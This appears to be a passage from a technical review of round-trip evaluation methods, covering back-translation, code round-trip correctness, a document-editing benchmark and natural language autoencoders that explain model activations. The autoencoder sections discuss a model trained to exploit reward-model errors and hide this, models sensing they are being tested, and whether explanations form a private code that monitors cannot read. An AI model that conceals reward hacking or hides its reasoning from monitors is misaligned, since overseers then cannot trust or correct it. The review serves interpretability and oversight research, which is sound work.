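Skorobogat and colleagues also inspected translations by hand. When an intermediate translation was awkward or too literal, the stronger models often kept the awkwardness when translating back, apparently because they had been instructed to preserve meaning and tone. The judge could then penalize it. This partly answers the objection that a capable return step repairs a bad translation, but not the objection about "tit for tat", where a faithful, literal return translation restores the English phrase.

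### High word overlap with lost meaning

Kopanov and Atanasova show that the choice of comparison still matters with current systems. They had four systems translate 200 English passages into other languages and back ten times. Two language models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, wrote the passages in ten genres from news to legal writing. The translation systems were googletrans, an unofficial tool for using Google Translate, and three small commercial language models.

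They compared the final English with the original using BLEU and xCOMET, a neural network trained on human judgments of translation quality. Higher scores are better on both measures. The table shows the results for the Qwen passages after ten round trips through Bulgarian.

| System | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| 4o-mini | 0.656 | 0.640 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.524 | 0.591 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.431 | 0.559 |
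| googletrans | 0.454 | 0.331 |

Googletrans kept slightly more of the original wording than GPT-5-nano but had a much lower xCOMET score. The same happened with the Gemma passages. On a longer route through Bulgarian and Russian, GPT-5-nano scored higher on both metrics, but its lead was much smaller in BLEU (0.371 to 0.293) than in xCOMET (0.525 to 0.235).

After about five round trips, googletrans reached a version of the text that further round trips left practically unchanged. Comparing the sixth version with the fifth would give a nearly perfect score, even though both were far from the original.

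xCOMET is an imperfect judge too. Kopanov and Atanasova found that it penalized legitimate paraphrases and treated formatting symbols as serious errors, while it was too lenient about changed terms in legal texts. SBERT, a measure based on the similarity of whole texts, ranked the four systems in the same order as xCOMET, which makes it less likely that the ranking is an accident of one measure. But SBERT gave even googletrans 0.925 out of 1 in the test shown above, so it would have been easy to mistake a badly damaged text for a good one.

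These results do not contradict those of Skorobogat and colleagues, who used a judge to check for changes in meaning. But both studies compare English with English, and neither grades the translations into the other languages.

### Describing code and writing it again

In one kind of round trip for code, a language model describes a program in ordinary language and then writes a new program from the description. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) calls this test *round-trip correctness*. The two programs don't have to look alike, but they must behave the same way, which a computer can check by running tests. In the paper, the scores correlated strongly with models' results on established programming benchmarks, which cover a narrower range of software.

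Running regenerated code is a stricter check than comparing its text with the original. Suppose a function lists customers from oldest to youngest, but its description says only that it sorts them by age. A new function written from that description might list the youngest first. Its text would be nearly identical to the original's, but it would fail a test that checks the order.

An obvious way for a model to score well is to quote the program line by line in its description, which makes the return step trivial. Limiting the description's length makes copying harder. Another useful control is to run the return step without the description. If the model still writes the right program, perhaps because the surrounding code gives it away, the success is not evidence that the description was good.

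Some inaccurate descriptions can pass even with these controls. A description might give the wrong reason for a calculation or claim that a slow function is fast, and the program rebuilt from it could still pass every test. A high score is therefore better evidence that a description contains enough information to rebuild the program than that everything in it is true.

*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) uses reversibility to evaluate models' understanding of code. Compression has an advantage over description because a computer can calculate the correct intermediate output. For example, a rule that replaces each run of a repeated letter with its count and the letter turns "aaabb" into "3a2b". A model that returned "aaabb" unchanged in both steps would complete the round trip perfectly, but comparing its first output with "3a2b" would reveal the mistake.

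### Reversible edits in 52 kinds of document

Laban and colleagues extend the method from single round trips to long sequences of edits. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents, each with five to ten editing tasks. Every task has a forward instruction and an instruction that reverses it. In one example, the model splits a nonprofit organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one chronological list.

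Some useful edits lose information. If a model sorts the sections of a report alphabetically, nobody can recover the original order from the result. The benchmark solves this by telling the model to record the original order in a separate file, which is visible, unlike CycleGAN's hidden signals.

After each round trip, the comparison program for that type of document scores the result against the original. For recipes, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. The score after k edits is

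$$\text{RS@}k = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2})$$

where s is the original document and ŝ is the version that remains after k/2 round trips. Since the comparison always goes back to the original, a model can't get a high score by settling on a damaged version that no longer changes.

Laban and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose comparison could have replaced their specialized scoring programs. Of 9,851 returned documents, they selected about 4,600 that were close in length to their originals, since large length differences make damage easy to detect. On these documents, ratings by the language model GPT 5.4 had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the specialized programs' scores, and simple measures of text overlap reached about 0.40. The language-model judges tended to overrate documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

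This comparison assumes that the specialized programs are correct. Laban and colleagues tested them by deleting parts of documents and checking that the scores fell in proportion, but they acknowledge that some errors probably go undetected. The low correlation is also a reason for caution about translation benchmarks that use language models as judges. Although a paragraph is easier to judge than a long set of accounts, a single wrong number can matter just as much in a paragraph.

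### Why one round trip is not enough

The researchers tested 19 language models on sequences of ten round trips, or 20 edits. The table shows the average scores, in percent, for seven of the models.

| Model | One round trip | Five round trips | Ten round trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
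| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten. This gap could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the first scores. A model that kept 91.5% of a document on every round trip would have 41% left after ten, and one that kept 91.1% would have 39%. Both models scored higher than that, and Kimi K2.5 scored much higher.

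Occasional severe failures, in which a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points, accounted for at least 80% of each model's total loss. After one round trip, 14.9% of GPT 5's runs and 18.5% of Kimi K2.5's had included such a failure, so GPT 5 seemed slightly more reliable. After ten, the figures were 71.5% for GPT 5 and 61.3% for Kimi K2.5. Later round trips involve different edits and documents already damaged by earlier mistakes, so they can reveal weaknesses that don't appear in the first.

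The averages also hide large differences between fields. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models completed ten round trips with almost no loss. But even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the researchers' standard of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. In a smaller test of image editors, none of the nine models scored above 65% after one round trip, although image and text scores are not directly comparable.

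These results describe models available by March 2026. Scores rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4 in 16 months, so newer models may well do better. The difference between one round trip and ten is more likely to remain relevant than any particular score.

### Skipped, trivial and canceling edits

The scores are informative about editing ability only if models attempt the edits, the edits require real work, and mistakes remain after the return step. Laban and colleagues provide much more evidence for some of these assumptions than for others.

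A low round-trip score could mean that the model never attempted the edit. To test this, GPT 5.4 was used to classify 12,409 individual edits by whether the tested model had attempted what the instruction asked, regardless of whether the result was correct. The model made a full or partial attempt in 93.8% of cases. It returned the document unchanged, returned almost nothing or produced unrelated content in only 3.0%. Even among the round trips with the lowest scores, 82.3% of edits were full or partial attempts, so low scores mostly reflect failed attempts rather than refusals.

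Partial attempts are a bigger concern, making up 16.7% of all edits and 9.5% of those in round trips that scored at least 98%. A model that completes only half of an instruction has less to reverse, so some high scores probably overstate its ability. The classification also depends on GPT 5.4, one of the models under test.

To prevent trivial edits, Laban and colleagues forbade edits that only add text and required instructions precise enough to have one correct result, which excludes requests such as "improve the writing style". These rules make the score more meaningful but narrow its scope. A model could do well on the benchmark and still be poor at summarizing or rewriting, two common tasks that nobody can reverse exactly.

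The assumption that errors almost never cancel has the least support. Laban and colleagues base it on the partly random behavior of language models, which is reasonable for random errors but not for a misunderstanding that affects both steps. If a model misreads the exchange rate in the same way when it converts accounts from dollars to euros and when it converts them back, the final accounts match the originals even though every amount in euros is wrong. Running the two steps in separate sessions doesn't prevent this.

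The researchers also report that they consistently found real damage in the low-scoring documents they inspected, which confirms that low scores are meaningful. These inspections can't measure how often errors cancel, because canceled errors produce high scores. Someone would have to inspect the edited documents from high-scoring round trips to find those errors. The main experiments include no expert ratings of these documents, so DELEGATE-52 has no equivalent of the comparison between translation scores and user ratings.

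### Conditions behind the favorable results

The favorable results for translation and code come from general-purpose models that nobody had trained to do well on the score. Laban and colleagues suggest their tasks could be used for training, but warn that a model might learn to leave documents unchanged or attach copies of the original.

The return step should also have no access to the original. If both steps took place in one conversation, the model could copy the original instead of reconstructing it. Laban and colleagues run every edit in a new session, and the translation instructions that Skorobogat and colleagues use contain only the text to be translated.

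The comparison between the original and the round-trip result must detect changes in meaning without penalizing harmless changes in wording. Tests can do this for code, and specialized programs can for structured documents. Translation relies on language models as judges, so it is important to check their judgments against those of people, as Burkert and colleagues did.

The correlations with user ratings and programming benchmarks are based on averages over many items. They support using round-trip scores to rank models, but they are much weaker evidence that the score is reliable for a single translation or edited document, where the return step can reverse an important error and hide it from the score.

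## Text explanations of model activations trained by reconstruction

Each layer of a language model computes an *activation vector*, a long list of numbers, for every token (a word or part of a word). These numbers carry information about the text so far and what the model is likely to write next, but people can't read them directly.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) converts an activation into text and back. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs on several of Anthropic's Claude models to find out what a model represents but doesn't express in its output. Nobody has a correct English description of an activation to compare the explanations with, so the training signal has to come from the round trip.

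### How the explanations are trained

The forward map is the *activation verbalizer*, a copy of the language model under study. It receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and it writes an explanation of fewer than 500 tokens. The return map is the *activation reconstructor*, another copy of the model with its later layers removed. It receives only the explanation and predicts the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors:

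$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big]$$

Here h is the activation scaled to length 1, z is the explanation, and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as the reconstruction error falls. In the NLAs built on open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

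Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

where h̄ is the mean activation. If guessing the mean every time gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.6. The NLAs they evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

They acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. A *warm start* gives the NLA readable text to begin with. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes short summaries of what a language model would need to notice to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During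 reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from its earlier way of writing.

The warm start was necessary. In early experiments without it, some NLAs began to write garbled text while their FVE rose, much as CycleGAN hid information in street maps while its round trip improved.

### Evidence that the explanations are useful

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

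A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models (models that score answers during training) and to conceal this. An AI auditor had to discover this motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The auditor did not have access to the training data that gave the model this motive in either case.

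The NLA's training text did not mention the reward-model errors either. But the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its verbalizer already contained some information about them. The explanations may have come partly from that information and not only from the activations. This hardly matters for the audit, but it does matter for the claim that an explanation describes a particular activation.

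Editing the explanations provides causal evidence. When Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet about a carrot, the explanation at the line break suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit references with references to a mouse, reconstructed both versions, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)}{\|R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)\|}$$

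where α sets the strength of the change. The edit succeeded about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" the most common new endings.

In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation made odd answers more common, and a random vector had less effect. The edit gave the model no number to repeat, so this is better evidence than the couplet that the explanation captured something about the model's situation. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through the public version of the model.

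### False claims by type

Useful explanations can still contain many errors. To measure these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input text from the Opus 4.6 explanations and check each one against the text. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about specific details such as quotations. For example, an explanation might correctly identify the subject as Korean royal history but name a source that does not appear in the text.

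The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved. The researchers also deleted individual claims and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the results were so noisy that the reconstructor was only a weak check on any single claim.

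Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes and confirm important findings by other methods. All these figures concern the input text, which anyone can check, and don't measure how often an explanation is wrong about the model's plans or beliefs.

### Starting from false statements

In July 2026, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested whether reconstruction training would correct an NLA that had learned to make false statements. They used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They warm-started one NLA on the usual summaries written by Claude, and another on false statements that Claude wrote, loosely related to each text. The table shows the results as summarized in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026). A claim counts as plausible if a language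 model judged it true of the text.

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The final FVE values of the normal and false-start NLAs differ by only 0.02, so comparing them by FVE would have missed that the normal one made about ten times as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning made the false-start NLA slightly more truthful but made the normal one much less truthful.

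Zhang and Turner propose two explanations, the first being that a little true information is enough for reconstruction. Even when Claude was told to write only false statements, it almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, it invented a Portuguese origin and a list of materials, but correctly gave the last word as "wheat". The last word matters because the activation comes from that position and helps the model predict what follows. The final paragraph of an explanation describes the last token, and earlier work found that deleting it ruins the reconstruction, while deleting both other paragraphs has little effect. In a side experiment, an NLA whose warm start used only that final paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67.

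Their other explanation is that the false statements follow a pattern. If texts about baking always led to false claims about fishing, for instance, the reconstructor could learn that "fishing" means baking, a wrong pairing like those in image translation. The experiment with the final paragraph supports the idea that a little true information is enough, but it doesn't rule out such a pattern.

Reinforcement learning did remove text that was useless for reconstruction. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA to end every explanation with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning, presumably because it was the same for every activation and used some of the limited space in the explanation. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it.

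The experiment used one fairly small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in the standard setup. The plausibility figures depend on which language model did the judging. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims with an FVE of only 0.61, so a larger model might respond differently to a false start. The comparison also suggests that FVE is only weakly related to truth, although the judges and texts were different.

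### Identification and discrimination

Denamganaï distinguishes two things an explanation might make possible. *Identification* means picking out the activation that the explanation describes from the activations of other texts. *Discrimination* means telling a true description of that activation from a false one that closely resembles it. People who use explanations to monitor a model need discrimination, but the training objective only compares each reconstruction with its own target, so it does not require an explanation to rule out a false alternative.

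In one example, an explanation made nine claims about a conversation, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" produced a *matched rival*, a false alternative that resembles the true description in all but one or a few claims. To compare such descriptions, Denamganaï passed each one through the reconstructor and measured how closely the result matched the direction of the real activation:

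$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(R(c), h)$$

where c is the description. A description wins a comparison if it has the higher score. The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations, with up to eight alternatives for each.

| Alternative description | Comparisons won by the original explanation |
|---|---|
| Explanation of another conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Matched rival with one false claim | 60.2% |
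| Original with one word swapped mechanically | 48.0–50.9% |

The result for matched rivals could be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8% and chance is 50%. The standard error is 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The mechanical swaps, which replaced words without deliberately making a claim false, all stayed close to 50%, so the higher figure for the rivals may reflect a weak sensitivity to truth.

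The rival explanations also worked about as well for identifying activations. Denamganaï could pick the right activation out of 40 candidates 95.0% of the time with the original explanations and 94.9% of the time with the rivals. Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a similar system, had already used its explanations to pick the right activation out of 1,000 about 96% of the time, and had warned that this did not make the explanations good.

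A geometric measurement helps explain why one false claim has so little effect. The reconstruction of an original explanation misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. A one-token edit turns the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, almost at a right angle to the existing error. Treating the angles as the sides of a flat triangle gives a new error of

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}$$

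The increase of about 0.06 degrees matches the average that Denamganaï measured for rival explanations with one false claim. Using an explanation from another conversation added 23.86 degrees.

The experiment tests whether the activation, as read through the reconstructor, supports "trademark" over "copyright", though a person who read "trademark" in the explanation could easily reject "copyright". Denamganaï considers the result an upper limit on what a human monitor could achieve, because the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer and the comparison uses the real activation, which people cannot read. But a simple classifier applied to the reconstructor's output was much better than the cosine score at recognizing altered explanations (0.903 versus 0.533, where 0.5 is chance). Denamganaï has not yet tried that classifier on the matched rivals, so a better way of reading the same output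 might improve the result.

The rivals also concern only facts about the conversation, which a monitor with the transcript could check without an NLA. The experiment does not test claims about what the model intends, which are more important for oversight.

### Testing for a private code

If the verbalizer and the reconstructor had developed a private code while training together, the matched rivals might have scored poorly because an outside model had written part of them. To test this, Denamganaï had a model from outside the NLA's training reword the explanations of 60 conversations without changing their meaning.

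The median rewrite moved the reconstruction 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's explanation. Shuffling the original words moved it 15.2%, so the reconstructor depends more on word order than on exact wording. The matched rivals kept the original order and at least 96% of the original wording. Denamganaï had predicted that the test would reveal a private code, but the result contradicted this.

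The evidence is not conclusive. About 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of the distance to another explanation, for reasons not apparent from the text. The rewriting model also belongs to the same family as the NLA, so the two may share patterns learned in their original training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the Claude models. Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French or reordering their bullet points caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops did not grow during training. Summarizing the explanations caused a larger drop, but summaries also remove information. These NLAs therefore seem to fail differently from CycleGAN. The reconstructor mostly uses meaning that a human reader can also understand, but many of the claims in the text are false.

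### Scoring information, support and writing separately

A false explanation can still be informative. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about Jonn Hart, a stage name for Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation correctly indicated that the text was revealing someone's real name, but the three names it gave were all wrong.

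They therefore score explanations for information, support and writing quality, using the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. For information, the judge answers questions about the source text, its continuation or the model's behavior from the explanation alone. For support, it also receives the source text and checks each claim. For writing quality, it sees only the explanation and counts defects such as contradictions and needless repetition.

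The researchers trained standard NLAs on three open models. An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Both quantities changed over the same training runs, so the correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes more errors. Still, FVE was a poor guide to whether the explanations were becoming more accurate.

This conflicts with the roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs. Zhang and Turner's normal NLA also became less accurate during training, so the decline may be more common in smaller open models. Differences between the judges could also contribute to the conflicting results.

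The explanations nevertheless became more informative about fine distinctions. Lek and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and tested whether a sentence's own explanation helped the judge determine who had lent the book better than the other sentence's explanation did. Early in training, it increasingly did. Denamganaï instead altered a claim about a single text and scored the result with the reconstructor, and found that the score barely distinguished the original claim from the altered one. An explanation can contain the detail that separates two similar texts even if replacing that detail with a false one barely changes the reconstruction score.

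### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues argue that ordinary reconstruction also fails to reward some useful information. When activations and reconstructions both have length 1, the lowest possible average error for an explanation z is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where μ(z) is the mean of all the activations that fit the explanation. Only this mean matters. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that says "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do. The best possible error is 2 with or without the explanation, so the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

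Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and rewards the verbalizer when the explanation helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy points northeast, the true direction could be north or east. The explanation "east or west" rules out north, so it now earns a reward. In this example, its advantage over an uninformative explanation is about log 2, or one bit, which is the amount of information it provides.

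The table compares Flow-NLA with standard NLAs. "Released" means an NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published, and "retrained" means one that Lek and colleagues trained with the standard method. Classification accuracy measures how well the judge, given only the explanation, answered questions about the source text.

| Model | NLA | Classification accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
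|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 79.4% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| | Retrained | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 84.7% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| | Retrained | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Retrained | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points compared with the retrained NLAs, and classification accuracy hardly changed. It was better at predicting whether Gemma would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, but slightly worse at predicting this for the other two models. Most of its claims were still unsupported. Its reward favors text that helps predict the activation, so a false statement can still raise the reward if it helps. Lek and colleagues warn that other differences between the runs make it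 hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new objective.

The figure for the released Qwen NLA makes the matched-rival experiment harder to interpret. Denamganaï assumed that the original explanations were true and used a released NLA for the same model, apparently this one. If more than 90% of its claims lack support, many of the claims altered in the rivals were probably already false. Replacing one false claim with another should have no consistent effect on the score, which would push the result toward 50%. Altering only verified claims would be a fairer test of whether the score distinguishes true claims from false ones.

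### Whether a description explains anything

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a conceptual paper with no new experiments, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to treating reconstruction as evidence for an explanation at all. They imagine an explanation that describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to identify the activation. The part about softening bad news explains what the activation does, but reconstruction can't establish whether it is true, because a false purpose that led to a similar vector would score just as well.

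They use this distinction to reinterpret the claim-deletion experiment. They argue that if the reconstruction score measured truth, related and unrelated false claims should be equally unhelpful. The related ones helped more, as one would expect if the score measured closeness to the right activation. This argument is less decisive because a related false claim can be partly true, as when it names the wrong king but still conveys the right dynasty.

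Šekrst and Geld also question how much the editing experiments prove. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" altered the model's choices, so the vector had a causal effect, but it might represent an instruction or a tendency toward certain answers rather than a belief about rewards. They object similarly to a main use of NLAs, detecting when a model suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic reports signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. More realistic prompts also tended to reduce these signs. An activation that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would produce the same pattern, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

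Šekrst and Geld's argument partly conflicts with the matched-rival results. They accept that reconstruction can support the identifying part of an explanation, but changing the identifying claim "trademark" to "copyright" barely affected the score. Reconstruction may therefore support an identifying description as a whole without supporting each claim in it.

They propose that researchers report identifying and explanatory claims separately, and test the explanatory ones by changing the activation and observing the model's behavior. The editing method already allows this. If changing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does, researchers can use the difference to alter the model's activation and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. They also propose requiring stronger evidence when a mistake would be more serious, and reporting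 the error rate for checkable claims alongside FVE.

### Tests based on auditing tasks

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, checked claims about causes against the model's behavior. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked again. If the model then answered correctly, the mark had caused the error. A judge had to determine from an NLA explanation of the activation at the final mark whether that mark had caused the error.

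Scores on this test improved in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning but not afterward, and changes to the NLA's design helped little. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They cite a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and other activation-based methods gave no advantage over the transcript alone in predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior.

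The explanations did better at revealing information that the model could not readily report. Qwen3-8B estimated a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language more accurately from explanations of a few activations than from the document itself. This held for almost all of the 32 ways the researchers phrased the question. The result is evidence that NLA explanations are more than inferior summaries of the text. Denamganaï cites Audrey Anurin's finding that released NLAs act largely as summarizers, and both descriptions may be partly right. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when given only the documents, so a better model could infer the information from the text alone.

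Averaged over 12 training runs, scores on two tests rose early in training, then fell while the reconstruction reward continued to improve. One was the book-period test, and the other checked whether explanations mentioned a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction.

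They also found more direct evidence of copying in an experimental NLA that received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens and had to reconstruct the last one. The quotations from the source in its explanations averaged 11.2 consecutive tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, while this NLA reached about 0.8, so much of the NLA's score could come from quotation. However, its results on the auditing tests were not noticeably worse.

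### Rewarding true claims directly

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for which a language model compared each explanation with the source text and with continuations the audited model might write. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations contained fewer false claims but became vague. For an announcement of a Korean-language event at Cornell, the standard NLA's explanation included false connections with Berkeley and Loyola. With the added reward, the explanation described only an academic event about Korean language or culture, probably at a university.

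Using the reward only for 50 additional steps at the end worked better. It substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text and made the explanations only slightly vaguer. The main drawback was that the NLA became worse at identifying concepts that the researchers had added to the model's activations.

Lek and colleagues had deliberately avoided this kind of supervision, arguing that rewarding agreement with the source text would bias explanations away from what the activation contains. The loss that Bazzani and Mossing found is consistent with that concern, because an artificially added concept is present in the activation but not in the text. Denamganaï instead proposes adding a training reward for distinguishing true descriptions from matched false ones. This would require reliable labels for true and false descriptions, which are hardest to obtain for claims about the model's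 own reasoning.

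## Which tests catch which shortcuts

No single test exposes all five shortcuts, so an evaluator needs a combination that suits the task. In the table of eight tests below, "yes" means the test usually exposes the shortcut when done well, and "sometimes" means the result depends on conditions explained after the table. The ratings are judgments, not measured detection rates, because the experiments behind them used different systems and tasks.

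| Test | Hidden signal | Wrong pairing | Copied input | Canceling errors | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturb or compress the intermediate output | Yes, if the signal is faint | No | No | No | No |
| Use an independent inverse | Yes | Yes, if it learned from true pairs | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Compare with paired references | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the measure detects small faults |
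| Check that the output has the target form and differs from the input | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Edit the visible content and see whether the return follows | Yes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Offer matched rivals | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chain several round trips | No | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Have people compare the output with the input | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

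### Disturbing and editing the output

A sharp fall in the round-trip score after weak noise or JPEG compression suggests that the return map relied on a faint hidden signal. The evaluator should also apply the same noise or compression to real examples of the target form, because a fragile return map would react strongly to it there too. Some hidden signals survive compression, so passing the test doesn't prove that a system isn't using one.

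Adding noise doesn't disrupt a wrong pairing, such as the swapped lakes and parks in the earlier example. It also doesn't expose a copied recipe or a false sentence in a caption, because neither depends on faint detail.

Editing the visible content can reveal the swap. The evaluator paints a new park onto the street map in the standard green and runs the return step. A correct return step draws grass and trees there, while a swapped one draws water. If nothing new appears in the photograph, the return step is probably reading a hidden signal, possibly one that noise would not have destroyed. Adding an object is more informative than erasing one, because painting over a road also removes any faint signal in the same pixels.

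This test can reveal canceling errors only if the evaluator tries the right change. In the earlier French example, the evaluator would have to replace *banque* with *rive* and notice that the score stays the same, but someone who doesn't already suspect *banque* has no reason to replace it.

### Independent inverses and shared mistakes

An independent inverse trained on real examples of the target form cannot decode a private code, but one trained on the forward map's outputs could have learned the code from them. An inverse trained on true pairs also exposes wrong pairings. If the forward map draws a lake as a park, the inverse returns a park. It is less reliable at detecting copying, because a separate translation program given untranslated English may return it unchanged.

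Models trained separately can still make the same mistakes. Two image translators trained on the same unpaired collections could learn the same swap, and two language models trained on similar text may get the same idiom wrong.

The inverse also makes errors, so the evaluator should first run it on correct outputs. In Bashkirova and colleagues' street-map experiment, which used pix2pix as the inverse, photographs generated by UNIT had an IoU of 0.124, and those from three versions of CycleGAN had IoUs between 0.210 and 0.224. An inverse this weak can identify a clearly worse system, but the small differences among the CycleGAN versions mean little.

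### Realism, references and the final task

Copying is usually easy to detect if the evaluator measures both how much of the input survives and whether the output has the target form. *TReFT* (2025), which concerns image translators built on flow-matching models, measures the first with a structure score and the second with FID. Lower is better for both. When the task was to turn horses into zebras, one training method did better than the proposed method on structure (1.1 versus 2.4) but much worse on FID (117.3 versus 39.2). A translator that left the horses almost unchanged would produce this pattern. Liu and colleagues also measure both similarity to the source and agreement with the requested content when they translate ordinary photographs.

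Laban and colleagues found it easier to judge whether a model had attempted an edit to a document than whether the edit was correct. A language model can therefore screen for copying even when it can't reliably grade the edits.

Measures of realism and diversity cannot establish that a street map generated from a photograph shows the right place. The review *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation with Content Preserving Perspective* (2025) describes several such measures, including the Inception Score, which uses a classifier to assess a collection of images. Pairing the maps with the wrong photographs does not change the Inception Score, because the collection of maps stays the same.

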